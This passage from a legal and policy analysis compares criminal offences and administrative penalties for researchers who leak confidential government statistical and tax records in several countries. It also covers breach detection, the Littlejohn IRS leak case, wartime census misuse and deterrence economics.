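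Binding both the institution and the researcher takes more paperwork, and each may assume the other is keeping watch. It is worth the trouble when the agency cannot supervise the work directly. In a campus centre, Statistics Canada's own analyst can supervise the economist and check the results, so the university's signature adds little beyond the personal oath. When the economist works from home or keeps the file on a university server, only the institution is close enough to notice a problem. Eurostat's scientific-use files, American education licences and Canada's Virtual Data Lab all require commitments from both.

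## Writing the offence and setting the penalty

The wording of the offence determines whether a researcher who leaks confidential records commits a crime. The drafter must decide which acts to forbid, what state of mind the prosecution must prove, who the offence covers, which excuses to allow, how long the duty lasts and what maximum sentence to set. The laws that the economist studying research tax credits might work under differ on nearly all of these points, so an email that could bring five years in prison under one might not lead to a conviction under another.

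### Which acts to forbid

All the main access laws punish disclosure, and they protect firms as well as people. Under section 214 of Title 13, the U.S. Census Bureau's statute, a sworn person commits an offence if he or she "publishes or communicates any information" whose disclosure section 9 prohibits. Section 9 also forbids misuse, but section 214 does not punish misuse alone. An economist who looks up a firm's sales out of curiosity and tells nobody could lose access to the data, but has probably not committed a crime under section 214.

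CIPSEA leaves the same gap, because section 3572 of Title 44 of the U.S. Code punishes only someone who "willfully discloses" protected information. Section 7213A of the tax code goes further, making it a crime for federal staff to wilfully inspect a tax return without authority, even if they never tell anyone. The maximum sentence is a year in prison.

The British research laws also punish only disclosure. Section 171 of the Data Protection Act 2018 makes re-identification a separate offence, punishable by a fine, but it protects only living individuals and so would not help a manufacturer. Germany's Federal Statistics Act forbids combining records to work out which person or business they describe, with a maximum penalty of a year in prison.

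Australia has the broadest wording. Sections 14 and 14A of the *Data Availability and Transparency Act 2022* (Office of Parliamentary Counsel, 2022) punish unauthorised sharing, collection and use of data, so breaching the data sharing agreement can be a crime. The offences cover snooping and re-identification as well as leaks. But researchers cannot work out what is prohibited from the offences alone, and have to read the rest of the Act, its codes and the agreement.

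A narrow offence of deliberate re-identification, like Germany's, seems the better addition to a ban on disclosure. It lets the authorities act before anything leaks, and researchers can understand it. It would need an exception for people the agency asks to test its protections.

### Careless and deliberate disclosure

CIPSEA requires the most proof. The agent must know that the law prohibits disclosure of "the specific information" and must disclose it wilfully. Someone who releases a table without noticing that one figure describes a single firm lacks that knowledge. The main offence in Canada's *Statistics Act*, section 34, also applies only to a person who "wilfully discloses or divulges" information.

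Recklessness is enough for guilt under section 66 of the *Digital Economy Act 2017*, which covers most British public records. In English law, people are reckless if they know of a risk and unreasonably take it. A researcher who suspects that a table identifies someone and sends it anyway could be guilty, but one who never thought about the risk probably would not be.

British law is stricter for tax records and official statistics. Under section 67 of the *Digital Economy Act 2017*, a researcher who discloses tax records in breach of the duty is guilty unless they prove they reasonably believed that the disclosure was lawful or that the information was already lawfully public. The *Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007* excuses people who reasonably believe that nobody could identify the person or firm concerned, but neither provision excuses an honest but careless mistake.

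Section 214 of Title 13 does not mention state of mind. The omission may have been deliberate, because the preceding section punishes census staff who "willfully and knowingly" make false returns. But American courts usually presume that a serious crime requires a guilty mind even when the statute does not mention one, so a court would probably require proof that the economist knew what they were communicating. It is less clear whether the economist would also have to know that the information identified a firm.

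The argument for punishing carelessness is that a leak harms a firm just as much whether or not it was deliberate, and that trained researchers have no excuse for skipping a check. The argument against is that researchers need to report mistakes quickly, and are less likely to do so if reporting one means confessing to an offence.

Australia sensibly allows civil penalties without proof of fault but requires recklessness for a prison sentence. However, the maximum civil penalty for an individual is as high as the maximum criminal fine.

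### Who can commit the offence

An offence written for employees may not cover unpaid academics. Until 1976, section 214 of Title 13 covered information that employees obtained through their "employment". According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Census Bureau's statute, Congress then extended it to staff members, people who had "sworn to observe the limitations imposed by section 9", and information obtained while "otherwise providing services". Those changes made the offence apply to sworn outsiders. The same act amended section 23, the basis for their sworn status.

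The 1976 act also removed officials' power to authorise disclosures that section 9 prohibits. Previously, disclosure was an offence if made without written authority from the Secretary of Commerce or another authorised official. Since the act, it has been an offence if section 9 prohibits it, even if an official has approved it in writing.

In 1994 Congress allowed local officials to check the Bureau's address lists, which Essex County and Denver had failed to obtain through the courts. It made these "census liaisons" subject to section 214 because of their role, without mentioning an oath.

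CIPSEA is less carefully drafted. Agents need not swear an oath, but the offence in the U.S. Code applies only to people who have taken the oath of office or "sworn to observe the limitations". An agent who has only signed a contract could argue that the offence does not apply. Agencies can avoid this problem by requiring a sworn affidavit, as the National Center for Education Statistics does of its licensees. A drafter can avoid it altogether by tying the offence to the person's status, as Congress did for census liaisons.

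Offences that depend on an oath also do not cover unsworn people who later receive the data. If the economist's unsworn colleague forwards census figures to a newspaper, section 214 does not cover the colleague, although a prosecutor might charge the colleague as an accomplice for asking the economist to leak the figures. The British offences for official statistics and most other public records do cover later recipients.

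### Defences and whistleblowers

Suppose the economist recognises a large manufacturer in the data and sees that it claimed a tax credit for research that, according to its survey answers, it never did. The economist might want to tell the police.

In the United States, section 9 forbids this disclosure for census returns, and section 214 contains no public-interest defence. In Britain, the rule depends on the record. The *Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007* permits disclosure for a criminal investigation, so the economist could give the survey answers to the police, but would need HMRC's consent to give them the tax records. If the economist had used council records instead, section 66 of the *Digital Economy Act 2017* would permit disclosure to prevent or detect crime.

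Section 66 also exempts "protected disclosures" under employment law, which cover workers who report certain kinds of wrongdoing through approved channels. Doctoral students may not count as workers. Section 67 has no such exemption, and employment law does not protect a disclosure that is itself a crime, so a whistleblower who used tax records would probably have no protection.

Section 66 separately exempts journalists for publication in the public interest. This clearly helps the newspaper, but a researcher who hands over the file may remain liable because they are not publishing it.

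Australia's Act permits disclosure to the auditor-general, the ombudsman, the information commissioner and the courts, but generally only when the body concerned demands or requests it, so a researcher cannot use this provision to report a concern unprompted. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's text also applies the penalties for unauthorised use "despite any other law", which could override whistleblower protections in other laws.

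A general public-interest defence would undermine the promise of confidentiality. Firms would have good reason to fear statistical surveys if any researcher could report apparent fraud, perhaps after misreading the data. The case for a defence is much stronger when the wrongdoer is the agency or another researcher. If officials were passing survey returns to tax inspectors, for example, an economist could usually report the practice without naming a firm. A narrow defence should cover cases where proof requires the records themselves, provided the researcher takes them to a named oversight body and not to the press.

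### After the status ends

Sworn researchers in the United States and Canada are bound for life. Section 214 does this with the words "being or having been". The British offences attach to the information, so they still bind a researcher whose accreditation has lapsed. CIPSEA does not mention former agents, but it seems to require only that people were agents when they obtained the information, not when they disclosed it.

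Australia's wording is riskier because it may not cover people who have left an organisation. The offence for individuals applies to someone who "has a designated relationship" with an organisation, such as a job there. An economist who resigns from a university and then publishes the data no longer has that relationship. A separate offence for an "entity" might apply instead, but writing "has or had" would have removed the doubt.

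The Act is due to expire in April 2027, which raises a similar problem. People would remain liable for earlier offences, but researchers would still hold data obtained under the Act. The government has until a year after the expiry to make regulations that keep some provisions in force and create new offences. Any delay could leave a period when the Act's penalties did not apply.

### Why $5,000 means $250,000

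The Census Bureau's affidavit correctly warns researchers of a fine of up to $250,000, although section 214 sets a maximum of $5,000. Congress raised the figure in section 214 from $1,000 to $5,000 in 1976, when it also raised the maximum prison term from two years to five, and has not changed the figure since.

A general rule on federal fines, in force since November 1987, now overrides the fine in the census statute. Section 3571 of *Title 18* of the U.S. Code allows a court to fine an individual up to the greatest of several amounts, including the figure set for the offence itself and $250,000 for any felony. Wrongful disclosure is a felony because it is punishable by more than a year in prison. The lower figure would apply only if the census statute specifically exempted the offence from the general rule, and it does not. The Department of Justice (2024) explains that the higher limits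 apply to tax crimes for the same reason, citing a 2005 appeal ruling, *United States v. Looney*.

The fine can exceed $250,000, because a court may instead impose one of up to twice what the offender gained or the victim lost. If the economist sold a manufacturer's figures to a trader for $400,000, the fine could reach $800,000.

The table below lists the main offences. The French and German rows describe the law in early 2025. An Australian penalty unit was worth $330 from November 2024, so 300 units came to $99,000.

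| Law | Forbidden act | State of mind | Longest prison term | Largest fine for an individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, Title 13, section 214 | Disclosing protected census information | Not stated | 5 years | $250,000, or twice the gain or loss |
| US, CIPSEA | Disclosing protected statistical information | Knowing and wilful | 5 years | $250,000, or twice the gain or loss |
| UK, 2017 Act, section 66 | Disclosing identifiable public records | Knowing or reckless | 2 years | Unlimited |
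| UK, 2017 Act, section 67 | Disclosing identifiable tax records | None, but reasonable belief is a defence | 2 years | Unlimited |
| UK, 2007 Act, section 39 | Disclosing identifiable official statistics | None, but reasonable belief is an excuse | 2 years | Unlimited |
| Australia, 2022 Act, offence | Unauthorised use | Reckless | 5 years | 300 penalty units |
| Australia, 2022 Act, civil penalty | Unauthorised use | None | None | 300 penalty units |
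| Canada, *Statistics Act*, section 34 | Disclosing protected information | Wilful | 6 months | $1,000 |
| Canada, *Statistics Act*, section 35 | Disclosing information that could affect market prices, or speculating with it | Wilful, for disclosure | 5 years | $5,000 |
| France, penal code, article 226-13 | Revealing secrets learned through a job or temporary task | Intentional | 1 year | €15,000 |
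| Germany, criminal code, section 203 | Disclosing secrets learned under a formal obligation | Intentional | 1 year, or 2 if for gain or to cause harm | Depends on income |
| Germany, Federal Statistics Act, section 22 | Re-identifying a person or business | Intentional | 1 year | Depends on income |

### One emailed table under four laws

Suppose the economist makes a table of research spending by county and industry. One figure covers a single firm, which anyone could identify from a public list of local employers because it is the only large manufacturer in its county. The economist copies out the table before staff have checked it and emails it to a co-author at another university, who has no sworn status or accreditation. The economist knows that nobody has checked the table but has not noticed that it reveals one firm's spending.

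**United States.** If the figures come from the Census Bureau, the prosecutor must prove that the economist was sworn, obtained the information through that role, and communicated something protected by section 9 of the Bureau's statute. The defence could argue that section 9 forbids only a "publication" that identifies a firm and letting unsworn people examine "individual reports", whereas the economist sent one private email containing a table. This argument would probably fail, because the Supreme Court in *Baldrige* read the ban as protecting the raw data that people had supplied. The email is probably an offence, with a maximum penalty of five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, unless the court requires proof that the economist knew the table identified a firm. Under CIPSEA it probably would not be an offence, because that law does require such knowledge.

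**United Kingdom.** The outcome depends on whether the table came from the economist's tax records or survey records. For tax records, section 67 of the *Digital Economy Act 2017* permits disclosure to anyone "by whom the research" is being carried out, which arguably includes the co-author. The gateway in section 64 requires everyone who uses the information to be accredited, so a court might read the same condition into section 67. If it did, the economist would have to prove a reasonable belief that the email was lawful. For survey records, the 2007 Act allows disclosure to an approved researcher but has no exception for co-authors. The economist would need to have reasonably believed that nobody could identify the firm, which is hard to argue when the table was unchecked. In either case, the maximum penalty is two years in prison and an unlimited fine.

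In Australia, prosecutors would have to prove that the Act did not authorise the email and that the economist was reckless about this, but not that the table identified anyone. If the agreement required a check before release, sending the email without one would be an offence even if every figure were harmless. The economist knew the check had not happened, which would probably be enough to prove recklessness. The maximum penalty is five years in prison, 300 penalty units or both, and the authorities could seek a civil penalty without proving recklessness.

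**Canada.** The prosecutor must prove that the economist took the oath in section 6(1) and wilfully disclosed protected information to someone not entitled to it. The economist meant to send the table but did not mean to reveal anything about a firm, so a conviction seems unlikely. The maximum penalty would be six months in prison and a $1,000 fine. If the figure could have moved the firm's share price, section 35 would raise the maximum prison term to five years, but the disclosure would still have to be wilful.

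If the economist had noticed the figure and sent the table anyway, courts in all four countries could probably convict. The main doubt would be whether section 67 allows British researchers to send tax records to an unaccredited co-author.

### Researchers abroad

Section 136 of Australia's Act, as published by the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, applies the offences to Australian citizens, permanent residents and organisations anywhere in the world. The offences also apply to anyone whose conduct, or its result, occurs partly in Australia, which includes sending an email into or out of the country. A French citizen who works for an Australian university could therefore commit an offence by emailing the data from Lyon to Melbourne. If the email went from Lyon to Paris, the Act would probably not apply.

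Section 214 of Title 13 does not specify whether the offence covers acts committed abroad. American courts presume that federal statutes apply only within the United States unless Congress indicates otherwise. A former sworn researcher who published census returns while in London would therefore still be bound by the duty of confidentiality, but a prosecution might fail.

The maximum sentence also affects extradition, because treaties commonly cover only offences that carry at least a year in prison in both countries. Canada's main secrecy offence has a six-month maximum, so it would usually not qualify. This is a practical reason to set the maximum at a year or more, even if judges would rarely impose it.

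### Whether the institution is liable too

A university cannot swear an oath, so section 214 and CIPSEA's offence do not apply to it directly. The general American rule on fines allows $500,000 for an organisation convicted of a felony, but it has little relevance here because only sworn individuals can commit these offences. Canada's *Statistics Act* has the same limitation, since it requires oaths from a contractor's chief executive and staff, not from the company itself. The British offences apply to any "person", a term that usually includes organisations in legislation, so a university that received the records and disclosed them could be guilty.

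Australian law explicitly makes institutions liable. If staff act within the actual or apparent scope of their jobs, the law treats their conduct as the organisation's, and one employee's recklessness is enough to make the organisation reckless. Sending a table to a co-author is ordinary academic work, so the economist's university could be guilty alongside the economist. For a serious breach, an accredited organisation also faces a civil penalty of up to 600 units, twice the limit for an individual.

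The Act is more lenient towards government bodies. They avoid a civil penalty if they took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence, a defence the Act does not extend to universities outside government. Their staff are not personally liable for civil penalties when the law attributes their conduct to the body. The Crown is also immune from prosecution.

A university should be liable if it failed to train its researchers or ignored warnings about them, because it can prevent those failures. It has less control over an economist who copies figures from a screen and emails them from home. Extending the due diligence defence to universities would give them a reason to train and supervise researchers properly, since those that did could avoid the penalty.

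## Finding and punishing breaches

A researcher who breaches confidentiality, for example by emailing an unchecked table to a co-author, is much more likely to lose access to the data than to go to prison. Agencies and data services mainly respond by retraining or suspending the researcher, and sometimes by barring the whole institution. No prosecutor appears to have charged an outside researcher under any of the main access laws. However, a contractor has gone to prison for leaking American tax returns, and governments have used confidential records in ways the people in them did not expect.

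### How breaches come to light

The table is most likely to be caught when the economist tries to take it out of the secure environment. In Britain and the United States, staff check results before releasing them. Statistics Denmark lets researchers export their own results through a tool that scans each file for microdata, and staff check a sample. Under its *Rules for data safety under the microdata scheme* (2022), every cell in a table must cover at least three people or firms, and the two largest firms in a cell may not account for more than 85% of its turnover. The economist's table fails both tests because one of its figures covers a single firm.

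Neither kind of check works if the economist copies the figures from the screen by hand. System logs can show that someone opened a file, but not what they wrote in a notebook. The agency then depends on a report from the economist, the co-author or a reader who recognises the firm. The firm itself cannot complain unless it learns of the leak.

Some data services require researchers to report their own breaches. Under Statistics Denmark's *Sanction rules*, users must report even a suspected breach, and doing so counts in their favour. The UK Data Service is a publicly funded archive that runs a secure environment called SecureLab. Under its *Licence compliance policy* (2026), failing to report a breach can itself lead to suspension and legal action, while researchers who promptly report and correct an honest mistake may get a lighter penalty.

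Reporting a breach can also affect whether the researcher faces prosecution. The UK Data Service tells users that the Office for National Statistics (ONS) will always seek prosecution for a breach of the *Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007* unless the researcher disclosed the information unintentionally and reported it, or clearly had a reasonable belief that nobody could identify the person or firm. The service designs its training to make the second exception hard to claim, so a researcher who discloses information by accident has a strong reason to report it before someone else does.

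The agency may have to visit researchers who keep files at their own university. The American education center can inspect its licensees without warning. The UK Statistics Authority's *Consultation Regarding Proposed Changes to Research Accreditation Criteria* proposes requiring organisations that prepare or host data to accept audits and report any actual or suspected breach without undue delay. They would also have to disclose relevant past incidents, including those on which no regulator acted.

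### A published scale of penalties

The Administrative Data Research Network's *Breaches policy and procedures* (2015) sets out one of the most detailed scales of penalties. The network, a forerunner of ADR UK, gave British researchers access to linked public records. Researchers faced 14 levels of penalty, from an official warning to a permanent ban from the network's services, other data services and grants from certain funders. Organisations faced seven levels, from six months' suspension to five years without data or grants.

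Each kind of breach had a minimum and a maximum penalty. For a first leak that the network contained, the penalty ranged from suspension until retraining to a permanent ban. If the leak was not contained, the minimum rose to six months' suspension. The minimum for giving false information on an application form was a permanent ban, so the network could punish it more severely than an accidental leak that it had failed to contain.

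The Administrative Data Research Network also set short deadlines. Within 24 hours of a report of a breach, a security manager had to suspend everyone on the affected project and on any other project that shared a member with it. The investigation was meant to take no more than 72 hours, and a committee then had 48 hours to set the penalty. The committee considered how sensitive the data were, whether the researcher had acted deliberately and whether they seemed sorry. It also considered timing, since a six-month ban could ruin an ongoing project but make no difference to someone who had just finished one.

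The UK Data Service now has a simpler scale. Its standard penalties are retraining, suspension for four, six or twelve months, and a permanent ban from either the most sensitive data or everything in the archive. It also gives examples of penalties for particular breaches, some of which involve the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), a major public funder of British social science.

| Breach | Penalty for the researcher | Penalty for the institution |
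|---|---|---|
| Not telling the archive about publications | Suspension until the researcher does so | None listed |
| Using sensitive data in an unsuitable place, or copying from the screen to take figures out | Temporary or permanent loss of access to data services and funding | None listed |
| Sharing results that staff have not approved | Temporary or permanent suspension | None listed |
| Breaking SecureLab's security requirements | Temporary or permanent suspension, and up to 5 years without ESRC funding | 1 year without data or ESRC funding |
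| Trying to identify people in less sensitive files | Permanent ban from ESRC data services and funding | 1 year without data, 5 years without ESRC funding |
| Sharing sensitive data with unauthorised people | Permanent ban from ESRC data services and funding | 5 years without data or ESRC funding |

The economist's email might count as sharing unapproved results, which could mean a few months' suspension. But the UK Data Service imposes heavier penalties if the results turn out to identify someone, as this table does. If the Service treated the table as sensitive data, the economist could lose access for life, and the university could lose its data and ESRC grants for five years.

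The ESRC seems very unlikely to cut off a large university for that long because of one email. The archive also considers how far the information spread, whether the breach was intentional and what penalties it imposed in comparable cases. It does not appear to publish how often it has used these penalties.

Researchers can appeal to the archive's director if they think the decision was based on factual errors or the penalty was disproportionate. The network's 2015 policy allowed appeals only over procedure. The newer right of appeal is broader, but using it is riskier because the director can increase the penalty.

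A ban is much less effective if the researcher can move to another data service. The network told other services about every suspension of a month or more. The UK Statistics Authority's draft criteria allowed it to share details of suspended researchers with all accredited processors. It could also suspend a researcher who had "negligently enabled" someone without accreditation to see identifiable data, even if the researcher had committed no crime.

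### Shutting out whole institutions in Denmark

Denmark has often suspended whole institutions, and for several years it published the numbers. It tightened its rules in 2014. Statistics Denmark's *Årsrapport 2022*, an annual report on its research service, lists how often it closed an institution's access each year and what it did to reduce breaches:

| Year | Closures | Measures |
|---|---|---|
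| 2014 | 24 | Stricter rules on breaches |
| 2015 | 19 | Information meetings with institutions |
| 2016 | 20 | Data security seminar |
| 2017 | 17 | Seminar and new export system |
| 2018 | 9 | Seminar |
| 2019 | 5 | Seminar and second version of the export system |
| 2020 | 7 | None listed |
| 2021 | 11 | None listed |
| 2022 | 1 | None listed |

In 2022 the research service had 528 authorised institutions and 3,665 active users, who exported about 250,000 files. That works out to one closure for about every 250,000 files, compared with one for about every 5,800 in 2015.

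Better software and training may explain much of the fall, but weak checking had presumably also hidden some breaches in 2022. Statistics Denmark did not assume the 2022 figure was accurate. It reorganised the checks on exported files and retrained the staff who did them, and they soon found more breaches. *Kvartalsrapport om datasikkerhed og leveringstider i Forskningsservice* (2023) reports that four institutions each lost access for a month after breaches found in the first quarter of 2023, and *Kvartalsrapport 2. kvartal 2023* recorded one more in the second.

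There were no closures in the third quarter of 2024. Statistics Denmark's *Kvartalsrapport om datasikkerhed og leveringstider i Forskningsservice 3. kvartal 2024* (2024) tentatively attributes the decline to a newer export tool. The tool shows users where a file may break the rules and requires an explanation before they can export the file. Neither Statistics Denmark's *Årsrapport for Forskningsservice 2024* (2025) nor its *Årsrapport for Forskningsservice 2025* (2026) has a section on breaches, so it is hard to tell whether the decline lasted.

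These figures are a poor guide to how many people or firms were harmed. A researcher who exports a program log containing scrambled identity numbers has broken the Danish rules, even if the log contains nothing else. The figures also omit minor breaches. Statistics Denmark does not penalise a single export of a table with too few firms in a cell, although repeated cases can lead to penalties for the institution. The economist's table would probably have led to no penalty if it had been exported with the Danish tool, but copying it from the screen by hand would have been a breach.

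Statistics Denmark introduced a new sanctions policy in 2024. After a first accidental breach, it now suspends the user and closes the project to everyone on it. The suspension lasts until the institution has submitted an adequate report and a plan to prevent similar breaches, and Statistics Denmark has decided the case. It does not accept promises alone, and suggests attaching evidence such as minutes of a meeting about the breach. It then takes about eight working days to decide.

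A second accidental breach at the same institution within two years leads to a one-month suspension, and a third to three months. A deliberate breach, such as trying to identify a firm, leads to a suspension of at least three months. In the worst cases, the office can shut out the whole institution or end its authorisation.

Aarhus University's *Guidelines and Criteria for use of Microdata from Statistics Denmark* (2024) warns staff that a breach could shut their entire research environment out of the data for several months. This threat may discourage reporting, since a researcher who admits a breach could cause the whole department to lose access.

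In September 2025 the Danish office opened a separate scheme for master's students, with its own penalties, presumably so that professors would not lose access because of a student's mistake. It developed the scheme with the economics departments at Aarhus and Copenhagen.

### The prosecution record

There is no known prosecution of an outside researcher for disclosing confidential records under Title 13, CIPSEA, the British Acts of 2007 and 2017, Australia's 2022 Act or Canada's *Statistics Act*, but this is not official confirmation that none has occurred. Agencies describe the penalties at length in their training and forms, but they do not appear to publish how many breaches they have referred to prosecutors. A case that a prosecutor declined to bring might have left no public record.

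In the United States, the silence covers both sworn researchers and agents, and without a count of breaches nobody can calculate a rate.

Britain publishes the number of accredited researchers, but there is no public count of incidents. The ONS has a policy of always seeking prosecution, but this is not evidence that it has ever done so. The UK Data Service understates the risk to researchers by mentioning a fine of £2,000, when a court can impose an unlimited fine.

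Canadian prosecutors have used the *Statistics Act* against people who refused to answer the census. In 2013 a Toronto judge acquitted 89-year-old Audrey Tobias of refusing to complete the 2011 census form. There seems to be no public case of prosecutors using the Act against a deemed employee who leaked data.

The explanation is simpler in Australia, where universities had received no data under the Act by November 2025, so their researchers had none to leak. The National Data Commissioner's office had also focused on helping agencies share data. King's review for the Department of Finance calls its approach in those years "explicitly facilitative".

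### The contractor who leaked tax returns

The closest prosecuted case is that of Charles Littlejohn, who worked on IRS contracts for the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton. Littlejohn copied Donald Trump's tax returns and later took records of thousands of the wealthiest Americans. He ran broad searches that hid whose returns he wanted, and moved the files out in a way that avoided the IRS's checks for large transfers. He gave Trump's records to *The New York Times* and the others to the news organisation ProPublica.

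The leaks became public in 2020 and 2021, when the two organisations published articles based on them. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration investigated, but the Department of Justice did not explain in its announcements how investigators identified Littlejohn. In October 2023 he pleaded guilty to one count of unauthorised disclosure of tax information under section 7213 of the tax code. In January 2024 a federal judge sentenced him to five years in prison, the maximum term, followed by three years of supervised release, and fined him $5,000. The IRS later said that the breach had affected more than 400,000 taxpayers, most of them businesses.

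Littlejohn had much wider access than a research scheme would give. Contractors who help run the tax system may need to search through named returns, while a researcher in a Census Bureau center sees only the files for an approved project and cannot send them anywhere. Those controls would have made it much harder to take so many returns, though a researcher could still memorize or copy down a few figures.

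The two also differ in intent, because Littlejohn knew whose records he was leaking and meant to make them public, whereas the economist did not notice that the table identified a firm. A sworn researcher who deliberately leaked tax returns from a census file would probably face the same charge as Littlejohn. Littlejohn's case shows that American prosecutors will act on a large, deliberate leak of tax records, but it is little help in predicting how they would treat a careless email.

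### When governments use the records

Officials acting for the government carried out the best-known misuse of American census data. In early 1942 the Census Bureau gave the army tables, without names, that counted Japanese Americans in small areas, in some cases down to city blocks. The army used them to plan the removal of these families from the West Coast to camps.

The Bureau also released names. Margo Anderson and William Seltzer, who studied its wartime files, found that in August 1943 it gave the Treasury Department a list of 79 people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. The list included their addresses, ages, citizenship and occupations. The Bureau took about a week to supply it to the Treasury, which then ran the Secret Service.

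The officials who released the names in 1943 probably committed no crime, because Congress had lifted census secrecy for war purposes the year before. The people named had answered the 1940 census under a promise of confidentiality, but a penalty for illegal disclosure could not protect them once disclosure was legal. The tables for small areas named nobody, so a law against disclosing individual returns might not have covered them anyway. In 2000 the Bureau's director, Kenneth Prewitt, apologised for its part in the removals.

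Most of the main disputes since January 2025 have concerned records that agencies use to run programmes. Title 13 and CIPSEA generally do not cover these records. Several disputes involved the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a now-closed cost-cutting unit set up by President Trump. In June 2025 the Supreme Court let DOGE staff use Social Security records while a lawsuit over their access continued.

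*Representative April McClain Delaney Introduces Bill to Strengthen Privacy Protections* (2026) alleges that DOGE employees accessed and shared sensitive information at Social Security, Homeland Security, the IRS and other agencies. McClain Delaney is a Democrat describing a Republican administration. Her account cites an October 2026 article by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, announcing that a court had ruled that the federal personnel office unlawfully disclosed records to DOGE.

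Another dispute began in April 2025, when the IRS agreed to give immigration officials the addresses of certain people they were investigating from its tax records. In August it supplied about 47,000 addresses. The government relied on an exception in the tax code for criminal investigations. In November a federal judge found that the arrangement was probably unlawful and suspended it while a lawsuit continued. Section 6103, the secrecy rule that covers these records, also restricts the economist's use of tax returns.

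A law that punishes individuals is a weak remedy when senior officials want the records shared. The prosecutors work for the same government, and an official who followed legal advice could often argue that any breach was not wilful. A superior's written permission is no excuse under section 214 of Title 13, but prosecutors would still have to bring the charge. Even a conviction would not recover the records or stop the next transfer.

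People whose records are at risk need to find out about any sharing and ask a court to stop it. The bill that Congresswoman April McClain Delaney introduced on December 3, 2026 would let courts order the government to stop sharing data in breach of the Privacy Act of 1974. It would also restore agencies' duty to report to Congress and make it easier for individuals to sue.

The bill also says that the Privacy Act should apply to the people who directed or carried out DOGE's actions, even if they were not federal employees. This part would only express Congress's opinion.

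## Judging whether criminal penalties deter researchers

Nobody has measured whether the threat of prison stops researchers from leaking confidential records. Criminologists studying other offences generally find that the chance of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. Penalties might still be worth having for other reasons, for instance if they reassure the people and firms in the records.

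### The expected cost of a breach

In the standard model of deterrence, a person breaches confidentiality only if the gain exceeds the expected penalty, which is the chance of being caught and punished multiplied by the severity of the punishment. A 1% chance of five years in prison and a 5% chance of one year both give an expected penalty of about 18 days in prison.

If offenders reasoned this way, a government could spend less on detection and compensate with longer sentences. Durlauf and Nagin use this trade-off to ask how a government should divide money between police and prisons while keeping the expected sentence constant.

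A breach of confidentiality leads to prison only if someone notices it, a prosecutor brings a charge, the court convicts and the judge chooses prison. If half the remaining cases passed each of these four steps, one breach in 16 would end in prison.

### What studies of other crimes have found

The criminologist Daniel Nagin, in *Deterrence* (2017), picks out five studies as convincing evidence on the threat of prison:

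| Threat | How researchers tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years or more for a third serious felony in California | Compared people who had two qualifying convictions with people tried for a second but convicted of something lesser | About 20% fewer arrests |
| Much longer federal sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia | Compared adults with juveniles, and Richmond with similar cities | No apparent effect |
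| Adult courts from age 18 in Florida | Looked for a sudden drop in offending at 18 | Tiny drop, not statistically significant |
| Adult courts at the age of majority across the US | Surveyed young men about their expectations and their crimes | They saw a higher risk of jail, but there was no convincing change in their behaviour |
| Short jail terms for not paying court fines | Randomised trial | Substantially more people paid |

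Of the five results, only the Californian one shows a clear effect from a very long sentence, and by that study's own calculation the cost of imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit. People in the fines trial faced only a short time in jail, but it was nearly certain if they didn't pay.

Policing has more consistent effects. In a randomised experiment in Minneapolis, police roughly doubled their patrols at some of the places with the most crime, and calls about crime fell by 6% to 13%. Nagin concludes that the certainty of apprehension deters people, because almost all the evidence for certainty concerns the risk of getting caught rather than what happens afterwards. Chalfin and McCrary's review of the economic research, *Criminal Deterrence* (2017), also found considerable evidence that crime responds to police and far less that it responds to severity. In *Perceptual Deterrence*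 (2024), Tyler ranks the speed of punishment between the two.

Some evidence suggests that harsher penalties deter crime. Italian prisoners released early had to serve the rest of their sentence if they reoffended, and each 10% increase in the threatened punishment was associated with 7.4% fewer convictions. Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation, doubts that the threat explains this. The prisoners with less time left to serve had also spent longer in overcrowded prisons, which might have made them more likely to reoffend.

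None of these studies involved researchers, and a leak is more like fraud than street robbery. Fraud may be harder to deter by patrolling. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robberies rose sharply but fraud was less affected. Still, two of Nagin's points probably apply to researchers. First, police prevent most crime by being present and relatively little by catching offenders later. Staff who check every table before it leaves a secure environment prevent leaks in a similar way. Second, people can lose their reputation and livelihood because of an arrest, whatever the court decides, and academics depend heavily on both.

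Nagin also finds diminishing returns to longer sentences. A legislature that raised the maximum for a secrecy offence from five years to ten should therefore expect little extra deterrence. Introducing a short prison term where there was none could have more effect, provided researchers thought courts would impose it.

### A worked example

Suppose that the economist is considering giving one manufacturer's figures to a friend at a consultancy. The numbers here are illustrative:

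- There is a 20% chance that someone detects the leak.
- If so, there is a 50% chance of a permanent ban from confidential data, which would cost the economist $300,000 in future earnings.
- There is also a 2% chance that prosecutors charge the economist after detection, and a 50% chance that the charge leads to five years in prison.
- The economist would pay $1 million to avoid that sentence.

The economist has a 10% chance of a ban, with an expected cost of $30,000. The chance of prison is only one in 500, so its expected cost is $2,000, even though the sentence is much worse than the ban. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

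| Assumption | Expected cost of prison | Expected cost of ban | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | $2,000 | $30,000 | $32,000 |
| Ten-year sentence, twice as costly | $4,000 | $30,000 | $34,000 |
| 30% chance of detection | $3,000 | $45,000 | $48,000 |
| Prosecutors charge half of detected leakers | $50,000 | $30,000 | $80,000 |
| Economist is about to leave research | $2,000 | $0 | $2,000 |

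The result depends most on how often prosecutors act. Prison would deter the economist as much as the ban if 15% of detected leaks led to a five-year sentence, instead of the 1% in the original numbers. An agency cannot make prosecutors bring more cases, but it can improve its own checks, and detecting more leaks would make both punishments more likely.

The last row gives the best reason to keep a criminal penalty. A ban does little to deter someone who is retiring or taking a job at a bank, so the threat of prison may be the only deterrent left.

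Even so, neither threat would deter an economist who accepted these numbers and had a $400,000 offer from a trader. Even if detection were certain, the total expected cost would be only $160,000. It would exceed the bribe only if prosecutors also charged more than half of the people caught. Secure environments that prevent copying are a better defence against bribery.

Real researchers don't know these chances, so they act on what they believe the chances to be. The model also applies only to researchers who know they are taking a risk. An economist who emails a table without noticing that it identifies a firm isn't weighing the risk of punishment. The threat of punishment could still make researchers check their tables more carefully, but this works best if the offence covers carelessness, which CIPSEA's does not.

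### Why the lack of prosecutions proves little

The absence of known prosecutions could mean that the penalties work, that researchers had little reason to leak, or that leaks go unnoticed.

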